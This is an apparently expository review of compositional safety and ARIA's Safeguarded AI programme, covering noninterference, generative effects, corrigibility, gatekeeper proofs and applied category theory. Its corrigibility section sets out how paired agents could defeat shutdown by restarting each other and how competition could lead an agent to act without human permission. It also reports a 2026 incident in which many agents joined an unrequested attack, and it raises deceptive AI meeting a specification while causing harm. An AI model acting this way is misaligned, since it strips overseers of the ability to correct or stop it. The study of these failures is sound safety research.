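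Computer security researchers met this problem decades before language-model agents existed. They studied a property called *noninterference*, which requires that nothing done by users with access to secrets affects what other users see. As *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts, McCullough showed in 1987 that noninterference can fail when secure systems are joined. He proposed replacing it with a stricter property called restrictiveness.

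*Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) gives an example of how confidentiality can fail. Two systems encrypt the same message with the same key, but one publishes the encrypted message and the other publishes the key. Suppose the message is a single bit m, the key is a random bit k, and the encrypted message is m + k, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. Each published bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message is, so neither alone reveals anything about m. Anyone who sees both can add them to get m.

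Ordinary assume-guarantee contracts can't rule this out, because they describe which individual runs of a system are acceptable. Suppose the secret is 1 and the output is 1. This is harmless if the system always outputs 1, but a leak if it copies the secret. To tell the difference, we have to compare this run with one in which the secret is 0. *Hypercontracts* (2021) extends contracts to such comparisons and derives an information-flow contract for a whole system from those of its parts.

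Other researchers have looked for versions of noninterference that survive composition. *Noninterference Analysis of Irreversible Systems and Reversible Systems* (2025) finds that only some do, and only in certain circumstances. Two of these survive in systems running in parallel only if the systems coordinate solely through actions that don't involve secrets. None of the versions it studies survives in a system that chooses between two secure ones.

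Measuring a leak doesn't make it compositional. *Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference* (2010) illustrates this with boxes of balls. Someone secretly picks one of three boxes at random, draws a ball from it and shows us the colour, and we guess the box. Here are two ways to fill the boxes:

| | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 | Chance of guessing the box | Chance if we also learn whether it is box 0 |
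|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filling | 2 black | 1 black, 1 white | 2 white | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Second filling | 2 black | 2 black | 2 white | 2/3 | 1 |

The two versions leak equally on their own. If another component reveals whether the box is box 0, the second version gives away the whole secret and the first doesn't. An engineer who swapped one for the other after testing it in isolation could make the larger system less secure. The paper's remedy is to let one program replace another only if it leaks no more in any surroundings. A similar requirement applies to replacing part of an open game.

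Honest parts can also make a misleading whole. In the contact-tracing example, two truthful reports led an official to a false conclusion. A group of AI agents could mislead its user in the same way without any of them saying anything false. The example does not give us a theory of when honest parts inform us correctly as a whole.

### Generative effects

Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *Generativity and Interactional Effects*, offer a general account of such failures. They separate a system from what we choose to observe about it, and call the map from one to the other a *veil*. Write φ for the veil and ∨ for joining. The veil has *generative effects* if

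φ(s ∨ s′) ≠ φ(s) ∨ φ(s′)

for some systems s and s′. This means that joining the systems produces something observable that we can't explain from our observations of each one.

In one of their examples, each node in a network starts white and turns black once the number of its black neighbours reaches a threshold. We observe only which nodes end up black. Suppose there are three nodes, all connected to one another, and two systems set the following thresholds. When we join the systems, each node takes the lower of its two thresholds.

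| | Left | Middle | Right | Nodes that turn black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Never | Never | 1 neighbour | None |
| System B | 0 neighbours | 2 neighbours | Never | Left |
| A and B joined | 0 neighbours | 2 neighbours | 1 neighbour | All three |

The left node turns black by itself, which turns the right node black, and together they turn the middle node black. The right node's threshold was already in system A, but our observation of A concealed it.

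Adam and Dahleh conclude that generative effects come from our choice of veil rather than from the system. The effects disappear if we observe the thresholds themselves or if we observe nothing. Spera's theorem fits this account if we describe each agent by everything it can reach and let the veil hide everything except the forbidden capabilities. *On the mathematical structure of cascade effects and emergent phenomena* (Adam and Dahleh, 2019) distinguishes veils that conceal a system's mechanisms from veils that forget some of its characteristics.

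This account also provides a way to measure some failures. In *linear* cases, we can represent each system by a vector space, and the size of the failure is

dim φ(S + S′) − dim(φ(S) + φ(S′))

where S + S′ contains every sum of a vector from S and a vector from S′, and dim counts the independent directions in a space. In the encryption example, S contains m + k and S′ contains k. The veil keeps only what reveals m by itself, so φ(S) and φ(S′) have dimension 0. Joining the systems gives (m + k) + k = m, so φ(S + S′) has dimension 1. The failure measures exactly one bit, which is the size of the leaked message.

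Computing the unexplained part directly requires joining the systems first. Adam and Dahleh use the *snake lemma*, a standard result in algebra, to compute it from the separate systems and what they have in common. This comes close to meeting Hedges's "grand challenge" of finding a mathematical object that measures emergent behaviour.

Most systems aren't linear, so we first have to translate them into vector spaces. Adam and Dahleh do this for graphs whose links run both ways. A link between points a and b becomes the vector a − b. If one graph links a to b and another links b to c, the joined graph's vector space contains (a − b) + (b − c) = a − c, which shows that a path now runs from a to c. The veil keeps only combinations of a and c, so the failure again has size 1.

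Someone has to find a suitable translation for each kind of system, and the measure counts how much new behaviour appears, not how much harm it does. For a safety engineer, the lesson about veils may be more immediately useful. A test that reports only "safe" or "unsafe" hides the information needed to predict what an agent will do alongside other agents, so it should also report what the agent would do if it received something it lacks.

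### Agents that accept correction

An AI system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or turn it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the four conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or shut it down, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

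The first condition can fail in a group because of an ordinary reliability feature. Suppose each of two agents shuts down whenever someone presses its button, and also restarts the other if it stops running. Each agent would stay off if it ran alone, but when both are running, turning one off causes the other to restart it. The fourth condition should forbid this, but testing either agent alone for the first condition wouldn't reveal the problem. The pair would pass if a shutdown command also told the other agent not to restart its partner.

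*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) deals with part of this problem. It gives a small set of values and proves that an agent with them is corrigible over many steps, even if it can copy itself and can't observe everything. Any successor or helper that the agent creates must also respect shutdown commands. This protects a family of agents that share a design, but it may not cover an encounter between two companies' agents, since neither may have created the other. The paper also proves that no algorithm can verify the safety of an arbitrary hacked agent, although a check is possible over a limited number of steps.

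Competition can also remove an agent's reason to defer to people. One approach to corrigibility makes the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it benefits from letting them decide. Suppose its plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2 to them, and they know which. Acting without asking is worth 0 on average. If the agent waits for a decision, people allow the good plan and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 1. Now add a rival that exploits the delay, causing a loss of 1.5. Waiting is then worth −0.5, so the agent does better by acting without permission, even though its values and uncertainty haven't changed.

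*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) points out that most work on corrigibility considers only one agent, and extends the uncertainty approach to two agents under human oversight. It calculates when the agents remain corrigible in the special case where they are unsure which of two types of game they are playing. These results do not establish whether larger groups of separately built agents would stay corrigible. The examples show only that testing each agent separately for corrigibility is not enough.

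### Evidence from a large group of agents

The clearest recent evidence about a large group comes from a July 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a population of autonomous agents took part in an attack that nobody had asked them to carry out. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reports that some agents reasoned carefully and cited their instructions, but joined anyway. Franco and Gershenson, who estimate that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, compare the spread of the behaviour to an infection.

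The incident shows that a group of agents can do harm that its operators didn't request. Because there was no comparison group, we can't tell whether the harm came from unsafe agents, from their interaction, or from both. To find out, an experimenter would have to give the same agents the same tasks separately and together, and vary which agents can communicate with each other.

*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* suggests changing how agents interact instead of trying to learn what every agent is like. Mean field games describe large populations in which each agent has little influence and responds to the population's overall behaviour rather than to particular individuals. The aim is to find conditions under which the feared outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

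For example, suppose that an agent who joins a harmful activity loses 1 and gains three times the share of agents who have already joined. If nobody has joined, joining brings a net loss of 1, so everyone stays out. If everyone has joined, each agent has a net gain of 2, so everyone stays in. The same agents can therefore settle into a harmless equilibrium or a harmful one. If we raise the fixed loss above 3, agents always do better by staying out, so only the harmless equilibrium remains.

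This calculation assumes that the agents respond to costs and benefits in a predictable way. Language-model agents might copy one another or misread their instructions, and a higher cost might not stop them. The kind of guard Zhu describes doesn't depend on that assumption because it makes an action unavailable whatever the agents want, but its designer has to know in advance which action to block.

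## The Safeguarded AI programme and its theory work

Safeguarded AI began as a plan to work out which of an AI agent's actions to block, using a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings. The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to it. In *Category Theorists in AI*, Baez (2025) called it the most important programme linking AI and category theory.

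### The gatekeeper

The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad". Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, started from the limits of existing safety tests. Developers give a model a finite list of prompts, or ask skilled people to make it misbehave. Either method can reveal a danger, but neither gives much assurance about prompts that nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a bound on the probability of harm that holds for every plausible starting condition. His plan requires three things:

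- A *world model* describes mathematically the environment in which the AI system will work. Human experts must be able to read and audit it.
- A *specification* states which outcomes count as harmful and how probable they may be.
- A *proof certificate* shows that the AI system, placed in the world model, meets the specification.

A *gatekeeper* combines these parts. Some AI models help people write the world model and the specification, others search for proofs, and a training process turns a powerful model into a controller whose behaviour is easier to verify. The controller goes into use only if a simple, trusted program accepts the certificate. If verification of the main controller later fails, a backup with stronger guarantees and poorer performance takes over.

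The plan relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. It takes some work to discover that 8,051 isn't prime, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it by multiplying. In the same way, an untrusted AI system can search for a proof while people trust only the checker.

Dalrymple's sample specification limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Suppose we model a power grid in 1,000 equally likely scenarios:

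| | Blackout if the AI does nothing | No blackout if the AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout if the AI acts | 10 | 2 |
| No blackout if the AI acts | 10 | 978 |

The AI causes a new blackout in 2 scenarios, or 0.2%. It fails a limit of 0.1%, even though it reduces the total number of blackouts from 20 to 12. It would pass a specification that compared only the totals. The people who write the specification have to choose between these rules, and they can't settle that choice with a proof.

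They also have to deal with probabilities that nobody knows. Economists call this *Knightian* uncertainty. Suppose the main power line fails with probability 1%, and the backup independently fails with a probability somewhere between 1% and 5%. The probability that both fail is then between 0.01% and 0.05%, which is below a limit of 0.1% whatever the backup's exact probability. Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that could express both kinds of uncertainty.

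Dalrymple aimed to show that the method worked in at least one narrow field, such as balancing a power grid or planning clinical trials, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. His motivation was a game-theoretic argument about whether rival AI developers could agree to use superhuman AI only with such guarantees. In his simplified model, people currently expect this path to take 30 years of research and yield 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI, so nobody wants to agree to it. If a successful programme changed these expectations to 13 years and 6%, mutual restraint could become a Nash equilibrium.

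### One language for many kinds of model

A world model often has to combine several sciences. In Dalrymple's example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity, so a model of the epidemic has to connect to a model of the grid. But epidemiologists and electrical engineers use different mathematics. Dalrymple lists modelling languages to unify, including differential equations, Markov decision processes, Petri nets, Bayesian networks, open games and the probabilistic programs that describe large language models.

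Dalrymple wanted the programme's theorists to design a *meta-ontology*, a framework in which others can define their own kinds of things, rather than a single list of the things in the world. He cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argues that the world's complexity is endless and that researchers should build in only methods for discovering it. Differential equations are an example of a meta-ontology, because they can describe how quantities change without fixing which quantities exist.

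The case for category theory is that these languages have a common form. Nora Ammann, the programme's current director, observes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that Petri nets, string diagrams and electronic circuits all consist of objects related under specific rules, so one framework could represent them all. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of such a framework to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the basis of most modern databases. Another reason, Baez guesses in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), is that software based on general, abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify.

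Ammann calls the choice a bet, which seems right. A common form makes it possible to state how two kinds of model connect, but someone still has to work out the details for each kind. In DOTS, Libkind and Myers ask the same six questions of every kind of system, but the answers for Moore machines are of little help with Petri nets.

### Twenty-two projects

ARIA funded 22 projects in TA1.1, the programme's theory area. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the projects were meant to produce a single "dissertation-length definition" of languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates.

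In February 2025, Baez listed nine of the 22 projects as category theory. They included Myers's project on DOTS, Capucci's on logics for specifying systems, and Amar Hadzihasanovic's on Petri nets that switch between modes of operation. Sam Staton's group at Oxford, which included Di Lavore and Román, worked on categorical probability. The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, where Ghani and Hedges also worked, was designing a programming language that could express categorical constructions directly. Judging by their titles, at least two more projects were categorical, one on string diagrams for probabilistic logic and one on profunctors, a generalisation of functors.

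Several others came from different traditions. Radu Calinescu's team in York worked on verifying random systems, Stefano Gogioso's company on faster calculations for verifying neural networks, and Vanessa Kosoy on a theory of AI safety based on learning. Mirco Giacobbe's project in Birmingham was on *supermartingale certificates*. A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average. If it is never negative, starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. Such certificates give the probability bounds that Dalrymple wanted, whereas the categorical certificates described earlier are simplest when every possible next state is safe.

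Myers was supposed to integrate the formalisms from all these teams. In Baez's opinion, that would have been a huge job.

### How the plan changed

The theory work narrowed first. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, posted on his blog Azimuth on 20 November 2025, Baez reported that Dalrymple had recently cut all but a few teams off from the main project, and that the others could now "do whatever they want". Three parts remained: software for programming with categorical concepts (the "categorical core"), DOTS, and a set of example applications.

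The change of plan seems to have affected the teams' work but not their funding. Some months later, ARIA stated that contracts and funding in the tooling area, which includes theory, had not changed. By August 2026 it listed 15 of the 22 projects as active and seven as closed, without giving reasons for the closures. It had already listed two of the seven, Kosoy's and one on communication between autonomous processes, as closed in early November 2025, so the closures may not have resulted from the change of plan.

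In the second change, ARIA moved £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, from machine learning research to tooling. It had planned to grant the money to one organisation that would host all of the programme's machine learning research, and had invited bids by 1 October 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple published on 28 November, announced that ARIA had stopped the selection. Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without ARIA's money, and that he would probably not have chosen any of the bidders.

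General progress in AI makes that reasoning plausible for finding proofs and writing models. It is less convincing for another part of the cancelled work, training controllers that are easy to verify, because getting better at proving theorems doesn't necessarily make an AI model easier to verify.

The applications changed next. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams had received funding for a first phase. ARIA had planned a larger second phase for physical systems such as power grids, and its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains why it dropped that phase in favour of cybersecurity. The original demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service. This plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, but they had, and a gatekeeper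 can't reduce the risk from a model that people can use without it.

By May 2026 Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple, who had become a technical adviser. She had helped run the programme since before it began. According to the new plan she published that month, the reasons for the changes were that AI had advanced faster than the programme's designers expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient, starting with software that is harder to attack. It is due to end in late 2027.

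ARIA funded this through a call for proposals on 20 May. Its *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams" (about £2.5–3.5 million each) and one "red team". The work runs in eight-week cycles. The blue teams spend six weeks building a component and proving its security properties, the red team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. By October ARIA was funding eight projects, whose targets ranged from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. It was still taking bids, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October as the cut-off for the next batch.

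### Papers, software and demonstrations

In November 2025 Baez expected Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others to write, by September 2026, a 300-page "thesis" on how the whole system works. It does not appear to have come out. ARIA's *Funded projects* still described the single theory document as an intended output in September 2026. In a talk on 27 August, Nachmany cited the 2025 paper by Libkind and Myers for DOTS, and listed a full written explanation of how to use its logic for certificates as a next step.

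The teams have published shorter papers. Dalrymple's plan included a list of research questions from around the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, and we can compare some of them with work by people on the funded teams:

| Question from the original plan | Partial answer | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Can one framework cover many kinds of diagram? | DOTS, by Libkind and Myers | Detailed treatment of most languages on Dalrymple's list |
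| Can it cover systems that mix sudden jumps, smooth change and chance? | Random clocks, by Lynch, Myers and colleagues | Random systems in continuous time |
| Can we define systems and specifications together? | Regular logic in DOTS, by Siqueira | "Or", "not" and "if … then" |
| Can we build a safety proof for a whole from proofs about its parts? | Composable certificates, by Capucci and Myers | Guarantees that something eventually happens |

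The last row shows the most direct success, because the original question asked whether the answer was related to assume-guarantee reasoning, and Capucci and Myers showed that it was. But the results in the table don't yet provide the planned language. Dalrymple wanted proofs about systems that combine neural controllers, continuous random motion and imprecise probabilities. The published theory covers some of these features separately and doesn't yet cover others.

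The software is at an earlier stage. Baez named Hadzihasanovic and Owen Lynch among those building the categorical core, and the Topos Institute demonstrated CatColab, its modelling tool, at the programme's Bristol meeting in August 2025. Ammann's plan also calls for a database in which many AI agents would work on models and proofs at the same time. Under the proposed design, an agent could be required to supply a proof with a change, so that every stored theorem would be true as long as the proof checker and its axioms were sound. If two agents' changes conflicted, the database would identify the constraint they had broken instead of listing the lines of text that differed.

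ARIA's featured example of a demonstration is a study of pharmaceutical supply chains by the start-up HASH. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test tools. This is useful preparation, but the original target was a certified AI system in use at a real organisation. The cybersecurity projects may produce something closer to that target, since each cycle should end with working code, proofs and a report of attempts to break it.

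### Can anyone write down what safety means?

Dalrymple organised the original programme around three objections. The first is that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. The second is that even with a specification, training an AI system that provably meets it would cost too much to be competitive. The third is that companies would use ordinary AI anyway.

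The first is the most fundamental, because a proof is only as good as the model and specification behind it. We saw a valid certificate for a water tank that overflows below the certified limit. For an AI system that acts in the world, the model has to include everything that could make its actions harmful.

Dalrymple's answer is partly to choose fields that scientists already understand in outline, where small errors don't quickly ruin a prediction and the main difficulty is the number of parts. A power grid fits this description, but a chatbot that advises distressed people does not, because no accepted model predicts how a conversation will affect someone. This answers the objection for some narrow tasks but concedes that it holds for the general-purpose systems most people now use.

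He also argued that a world model needn't be exact. It can give a range where a probability is unknown, and a monitor can raise an alarm when incoming data contradict the model. Both ideas help but have limits. A model with ranges wide enough to cover everything we don't know may be too vague for us to prove anything useful. In the grid example, if the backup might fail up to 20% of the time, the probability of a blackout could be as high as 0.2%, and we could no longer prove that it stays below 0.1%. A monitor can detect only the errors that show up in its data, possibly after the harm has begun.

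The plan also relies on AI systems to help experts write the models and specifications. It doesn't help here that proofs are easier to check than to find, because a program can check a proof against a specification but can't check whether the specification matches what people want. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants software that shows human auditors the edge cases and hidden assumptions. She also leaves open whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. So the programme still depends on AI systems being aligned to some degree, especially when they help write the models and specifications.

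In 2025, Alex, a reader of Baez's blog, raised the related worry that filtering a neural network's outputs may not be enough without a theory of what happens inside it, because neural networks can be deceptive. Baez replied that Dalrymple was designing the box and deliberately took no position on how the AI inside it works. This answers part of the worry, since a deceptive system can't get a false theorem past a sound checker. But the system could still look for a design that meets the specification and does harm in a way the specification doesn't mention.

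The shift to cybersecurity makes the first objection easier to answer. ARIA argues that attacks made purely by sending data to a computer exploit code that behaves in ways its designers didn't intend. If we could specify how the code may behave and prove that it always meets that specification, such attackers would have nothing to exploit. Some evidence for this comes from HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood expert attackers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter.

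But the argument doesn't cover phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks, such as information revealed by a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that attacks that don't rely on phishing, other social engineering or compromised suppliers account for only 30–40% of cyberattack costs. Even for these attacks, ARIA accepts that a specification may be incomplete or a team may overlook a kind of attack, so it pays for a red team.

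The objection that formal verification is too expensive has weakened considerably. According to ARIA, verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 operating system kernel took about 27 person-years, but it also cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which AI models wrote verified code for 27% to 82% of the tasks, depending on the programming language. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

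This supports Dalrymple's prediction that general AI progress would supply the proofs. It also changes what the theory teams need to contribute. When proofs were hard to produce, any framework that let engineers reuse them was clearly useful. As proofs become easier to produce, the harder problem is to state what to prove about systems that aren't just software, and to know that the statement is right. A common modelling language could help with writing the statement, but knowing whether it is right depends on people who know the system it describes, such as a power grid or a hospital.

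A method for making AI systems that reliably meet any given specification would also work for someone with a harmful specification. Dalrymple therefore planned to keep the machine learning research in a secure organisation and make the theory and checking tools open to all. He also set aside part of the programme for social scientists to study how the people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable.

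### How much of this is about agents?

As Baez said, the programme is mainly about instructing AI systems and checking their work, not building them. Corfield, one of the funded researchers, describes the aim in the slides *Category-theoretic systems theory* (2025) as guaranteeing the behaviour of cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical equipment. Capucci, another funded researcher, called the work "next-gen control theory" in a comment on Baez's post. He said that much of it combines existing methods, and that what's new is mostly doing all of it at once.

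Agents were more prominent in the original plan. Dalrymple was concerned with AI systems too powerful to put on the internet but not yet too intelligent to contain. In an interview that Baez quoted, he proposed to keep such a system inside a closed workflow and use it to design special-purpose agents, each with guarantees for a particular use. The gatekeeper would then have to predict the consequences of the agents' actions.

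Even there, the mathematics represents the agent as a neural network that fills a gap in the world model. The network receives observations and returns actions, like the controller of a heating system. The proof is about what happens in the environment, so it doesn't require a description of what the agent believes or wants. The list of languages to unify included open games, which would have allowed other strategic players in the environment, but the published theory papers in the table above don't cover open games.

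The closest link to agent foundations was Kosoy's work. Kosoy and Alexander Appel had developed a theory of agents that reason about a world they are part of. Dalrymple noticed that their way of combining probability with Knightian uncertainty closely matched one that computer scientists had found independently, and he asked the theory teams to unify the two. He wanted to use it to describe uncertain environments, whereas Kosoy and Appel had needed it for agents. Kosoy's project is one of the seven that have closed. Alessandro Abate's project on certifying AI agents is still active.

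In the 2026 plan, agents are mostly workers. Fleets of them would write code, models and proofs, while a small human team directs the work and audits the results. When the agent itself is the danger, as in the cybersecurity work on containment, the proof can be about the software that confines it. The builders of that software need an accurate description of the code and hardware around the agent, but they don't need to describe the agent's goals.

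## Software, applications and the charge of mere redescription

ARIA's investment in category theory is worthwhile only if the mathematics helps people do something they couldn't easily do before. The most common criticism of applied category theory is that researchers restate known ideas in harder language without producing any new prediction or algorithm.

Cook (2019), in *How category theory is applied*, suspects that many supposed applications are "post hoc glosses" on ideas discovered in a more tangible setting. *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?* (Pierre R, 2025) reports a professor's more precise question to a student: is category theory mainly a concise language for AI researchers, or do its theorems yield results that would otherwise be impossible or much harder to prove?

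Most of the work on lenses fails this test, since it mainly rederives known results. Adam and Dahleh's method for calculating generative effects comes closer, but its examples are simple networks, not AI systems.

*ACT pedagogy and hype (cross post)* (Downes, 2024) quotes Patrick Nicodemus, who thinks applied category theory deserves more scrutiny than category theory in topology or programming languages, where it has a long record of success. In the same discussion, Ryan Wisnesky, who leads the database company Conexus, said that the first time he ran a categorical operation for moving data between databases, it turned Alice, Bob and Charlie into 1, 2 and 3. The answer was mathematically correct, since the two sets have the same structure, but useless to anyone who needed the names. In *The mythology of category theory*, Cook (2026) rejects the belief behind such disappointments, that category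 theory can deliver specific outputs without specific inputs.

### What a shared language can save

One reply is that restating a problem can save work. Cook quotes the philosopher Colin McLarty, who says that category theory clears away masses of trivial problems so that the hard ones stand out, though it doesn't solve the hard ones itself. For example, Capucci and Myers's safety certificates reuse existing theorems about Moore machines.

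Another reply uses examples from software. In *Applied category theory*, Cook describes a conversation with Erik Meijer as the turning point. Meijer said that categorical thinking had guided his design of LINQ, a system for writing database queries inside ordinary programs. Cook had not previously heard of category theory guiding a practical discovery rather than restating one. In *Is Category Theory Practical?*, Deranged Mathematician cites SageMath, a mathematics program that organises its objects into categories and can automatically build new methods out of existing ones.

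Baez makes a third argument in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (Wolchover, 2026). If an epidemiologist types "35" into a conventional program, nothing records whether it means 35 dollars, 35 people or 35 doses, so the program can't catch a mix-up. Such mix-ups do cause errors, but programmers can attach units to numbers without category theory. The case for category theory is stronger when the task is to check whole models as they are joined. For example, a polynomial interface can rule out sending "on" to a heater that is showing a fault.

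These replies don't show that the benefits are worth the effort of learning the language. Hadzihasanovic told Wolchover that when category theorists offer to rebuild a model from first principles, its owners ask how long that will take. Baez told Downes and others that he needed ten years, and collaborators who knew both epidemiology and computer science, before he could help anyone create useful software. AI systems that write code may now shorten the work, but they also make the conventional alternative quicker.

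### The Open Game Engine

The *Open Game Engine* is a Haskell library for building open games and checking their equilibria. A modeller writes each piece separately, stating what it receives, what it passes on and who decides what. The engine joins the pieces and, given a strategy for every player, reports whether any player could gain by changing their own. *Composing games into complex institutions* (2021) uses it on farmers who share an irrigation canal and can either open their gates responsibly or flood their fields. The engine confirms that flooding by everyone is an equilibrium when nobody monitors the farmers.

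CyberCat Institute's *A software engine for game theoretic modelling part 2* (2022) applies the engine to a simplified version of the protocol behind Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together). In each episode, a *proposer* may add a block of records to the chain, and two *validators* each vote for the block they regard as the latest. The protocol rewards them in the next episode if their choices lie on the chain with the most votes.

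Because the rewards come later, a single episode is an open game that needs a context, which consists of the chain so far (the history) and a continuation that calculates the rewards from the next episode. In the first context, the chain has no forks and everyone is honest. The proposer builds on the latest block, the validators vote for the new one, and the engine finds that nobody can gain by deviating.

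In the second context, the previous proposer has held back a block until after the current proposer published theirs. The validators now see two new blocks without votes, the honest one and the late one. The engine gives these results:

| Validators' strategy | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| Both vote for the honest block | Yes |
| Both vote for the attacker's late block | Yes |
| Each picks one of the two at random | No |

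The second row shows the important finding. Once the late block has arrived, the rewards give a validator no reason to abandon it if the other validator is voting for it.

CyberCat Institute's explanation of the third row, that the validators lack coordination, can't be complete. Suppose matching votes earn each validator 2 and mismatched votes earn nothing. If both validators pick a block evenly at random, each earns 1 on average whichever block they vote for, so neither gains by switching and random voting is an equilibrium. The engine's result must therefore depend on some further detail, such as how the model treats a split vote or whether a validator can vote for an older block.

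Ordinary game theory would have been enough to find the main result. With the late block in place, the validators are in the same position as the two people in the meeting-place game, and a two-by-two table shows both equilibria. An earlier paper had already described the attack, and the analysts inserted the late block by hand. The engine can't easily represent a proposer who chooses when to publish, although CyberCat Institute notes that this is hard to represent with game trees too. The engine's advantage was that it reduced rebuilding. The analysts reused almost all of the first model in the second, and they could have changed the validators' rewards in one place without touching the rest.

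### A commercial test

The Ethereum Foundation's *ESP grantee roundup July 21* (2021) lists the engine among the projects the foundation supported. In 2023 the engine became the basis of a company, 20squares, which the CyberCat Institute describes as profitable. One of the company's analyses contributed to a decision about a working system.

Lido pools people's deposits for Ethereum staking and gives them tokens called stETH in return. Holders of a different token vote on changes to Lido, so they could approve something that harms the depositors. Lido's *Dual Governance* describes a defence. Depositors can delay decisions by locking up 1% of all stETH, and if they lock up 10% they can block decisions until they have withdrawn their money. 20squares studied the incentives with the engine, while another team, CollectifDAO, simulated a population of depositors. They recommended these ranges:

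| Share of stETH needed | Proposed | 20squares | CollectifDAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| To delay decisions | 1% | 0.15–1.36% | 0.75–1.5% |
| To block decisions until depositors leave | 10% | 10–30% | 7.5–12.5% |

20squares found no critical vulnerabilities. It concluded that the mechanism mostly works against plainly malicious proposals but might not work when a proposal's consequences are unclear. It reported that the game-theoretic model alone couldn't determine the values, so its ranges rely partly on other analyses. Lido's analysts recommended the proposed values, and the formal proposal, *LIP-28*, cites both studies.

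A reviewer who did not use open games had already found more serious problems in an earlier design. Certora's *The Double-Edged DAO Sword* describes an attacker who borrows stETH, locks it up to trigger a delay, then unlocks and repays it within the same block. The attack would stop Lido's decisions for 24 hours at almost no cost, and the attacker could repeat it the next day. The reviewer also used TLA+, a formal verification tool, to check the design's possible states. Lido responded by requiring depositors to keep their tokens locked for a minimum time. 20squares analysed a later version that included this fix, so we can't rank the two methods by what they found. A fair comparison would need two teams to analyse the same design independently, one with open games and one without.

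20squares' *Auction Simulations under PBS* (2022) uses open games to model the auctions in which companies compete to build Ethereum blocks. Other researchers study similar systems with different tools. In *To Compete or Collude*, Thiery, Wu and colleagues use empirical game-theoretic analysis to study bidding in these auctions. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) introduces its own rules for joining games that run on different layers of a blockchain. Analysts evidently want to build large games from small ones, but they have several ways to do it.

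### CatColab and StockFlow

CatColab, the Topos Institute's modelling software, is for building models together without writing code. *ACT for modeling* gives the general argument for such tools. When a model exists only as a program, its assumptions are hard to inspect or change, and combining it with another model is even harder. A model should instead consist of clearly organised parts that people from different disciplines can read.

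CatColab runs in a web browser. Users choose a *logic*, which fixes the kinds of objects and links a model may contain, and then add instances of them. One logic is for *causal loop diagrams*, in which an arrow from one quantity to another has a plus sign if increasing the first raises the second, and a minus sign if it lowers the second. Suppose more infections cause more fear (+), more fear leads to fewer contacts (−), and more contacts cause more infections (+). Multiplying the signs around the loop gives a minus, so the loop restrains the epidemic. The software can search a large diagram for all such loops.

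People who draw these diagrams have always multiplied the signs, so the calculation is a redescription. The gain is in the software, which can run the same search on biologists' networks of genes that activate or inhibit one another, because those networks have the same signed structure.

Adoption is easier to judge for StockFlow, a related package for epidemiologists. Its diagrams show groups of people, such as the susceptible and the infected, and the flows between them. Baez developed it with Topos and Nate Osgood, a computer scientist who worked on Canada's pandemic response and was frustrated that existing software couldn't combine knowledge from different fields. In March 2026 Wolchover reported that StockFlow had not yet spread among epidemiologists, although Osgood was teaching it to his students.

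### Categorical deep learning

In the 2024 position paper *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures*, Bruno Gavranović, Paul Lessard and colleagues proposed category theory as a single theory of neural network architectures. They proposed deriving a network's form from the structure of its data. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. To process any list, we need only a starting value and a rule for updating that value with each item. If the rule is a small neural network, the result is a *recurrent network*, which processes a sentence one word at a time. Starting from trees instead of lists gives a network that combines branches.

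Both kinds of network already existed, so deriving them did not answer the charge of redescription. The paper expressed the hope that the same method would lead to better architectures. Baez (2024) warned that readers couldn't simply study it and quickly start applying category theory.

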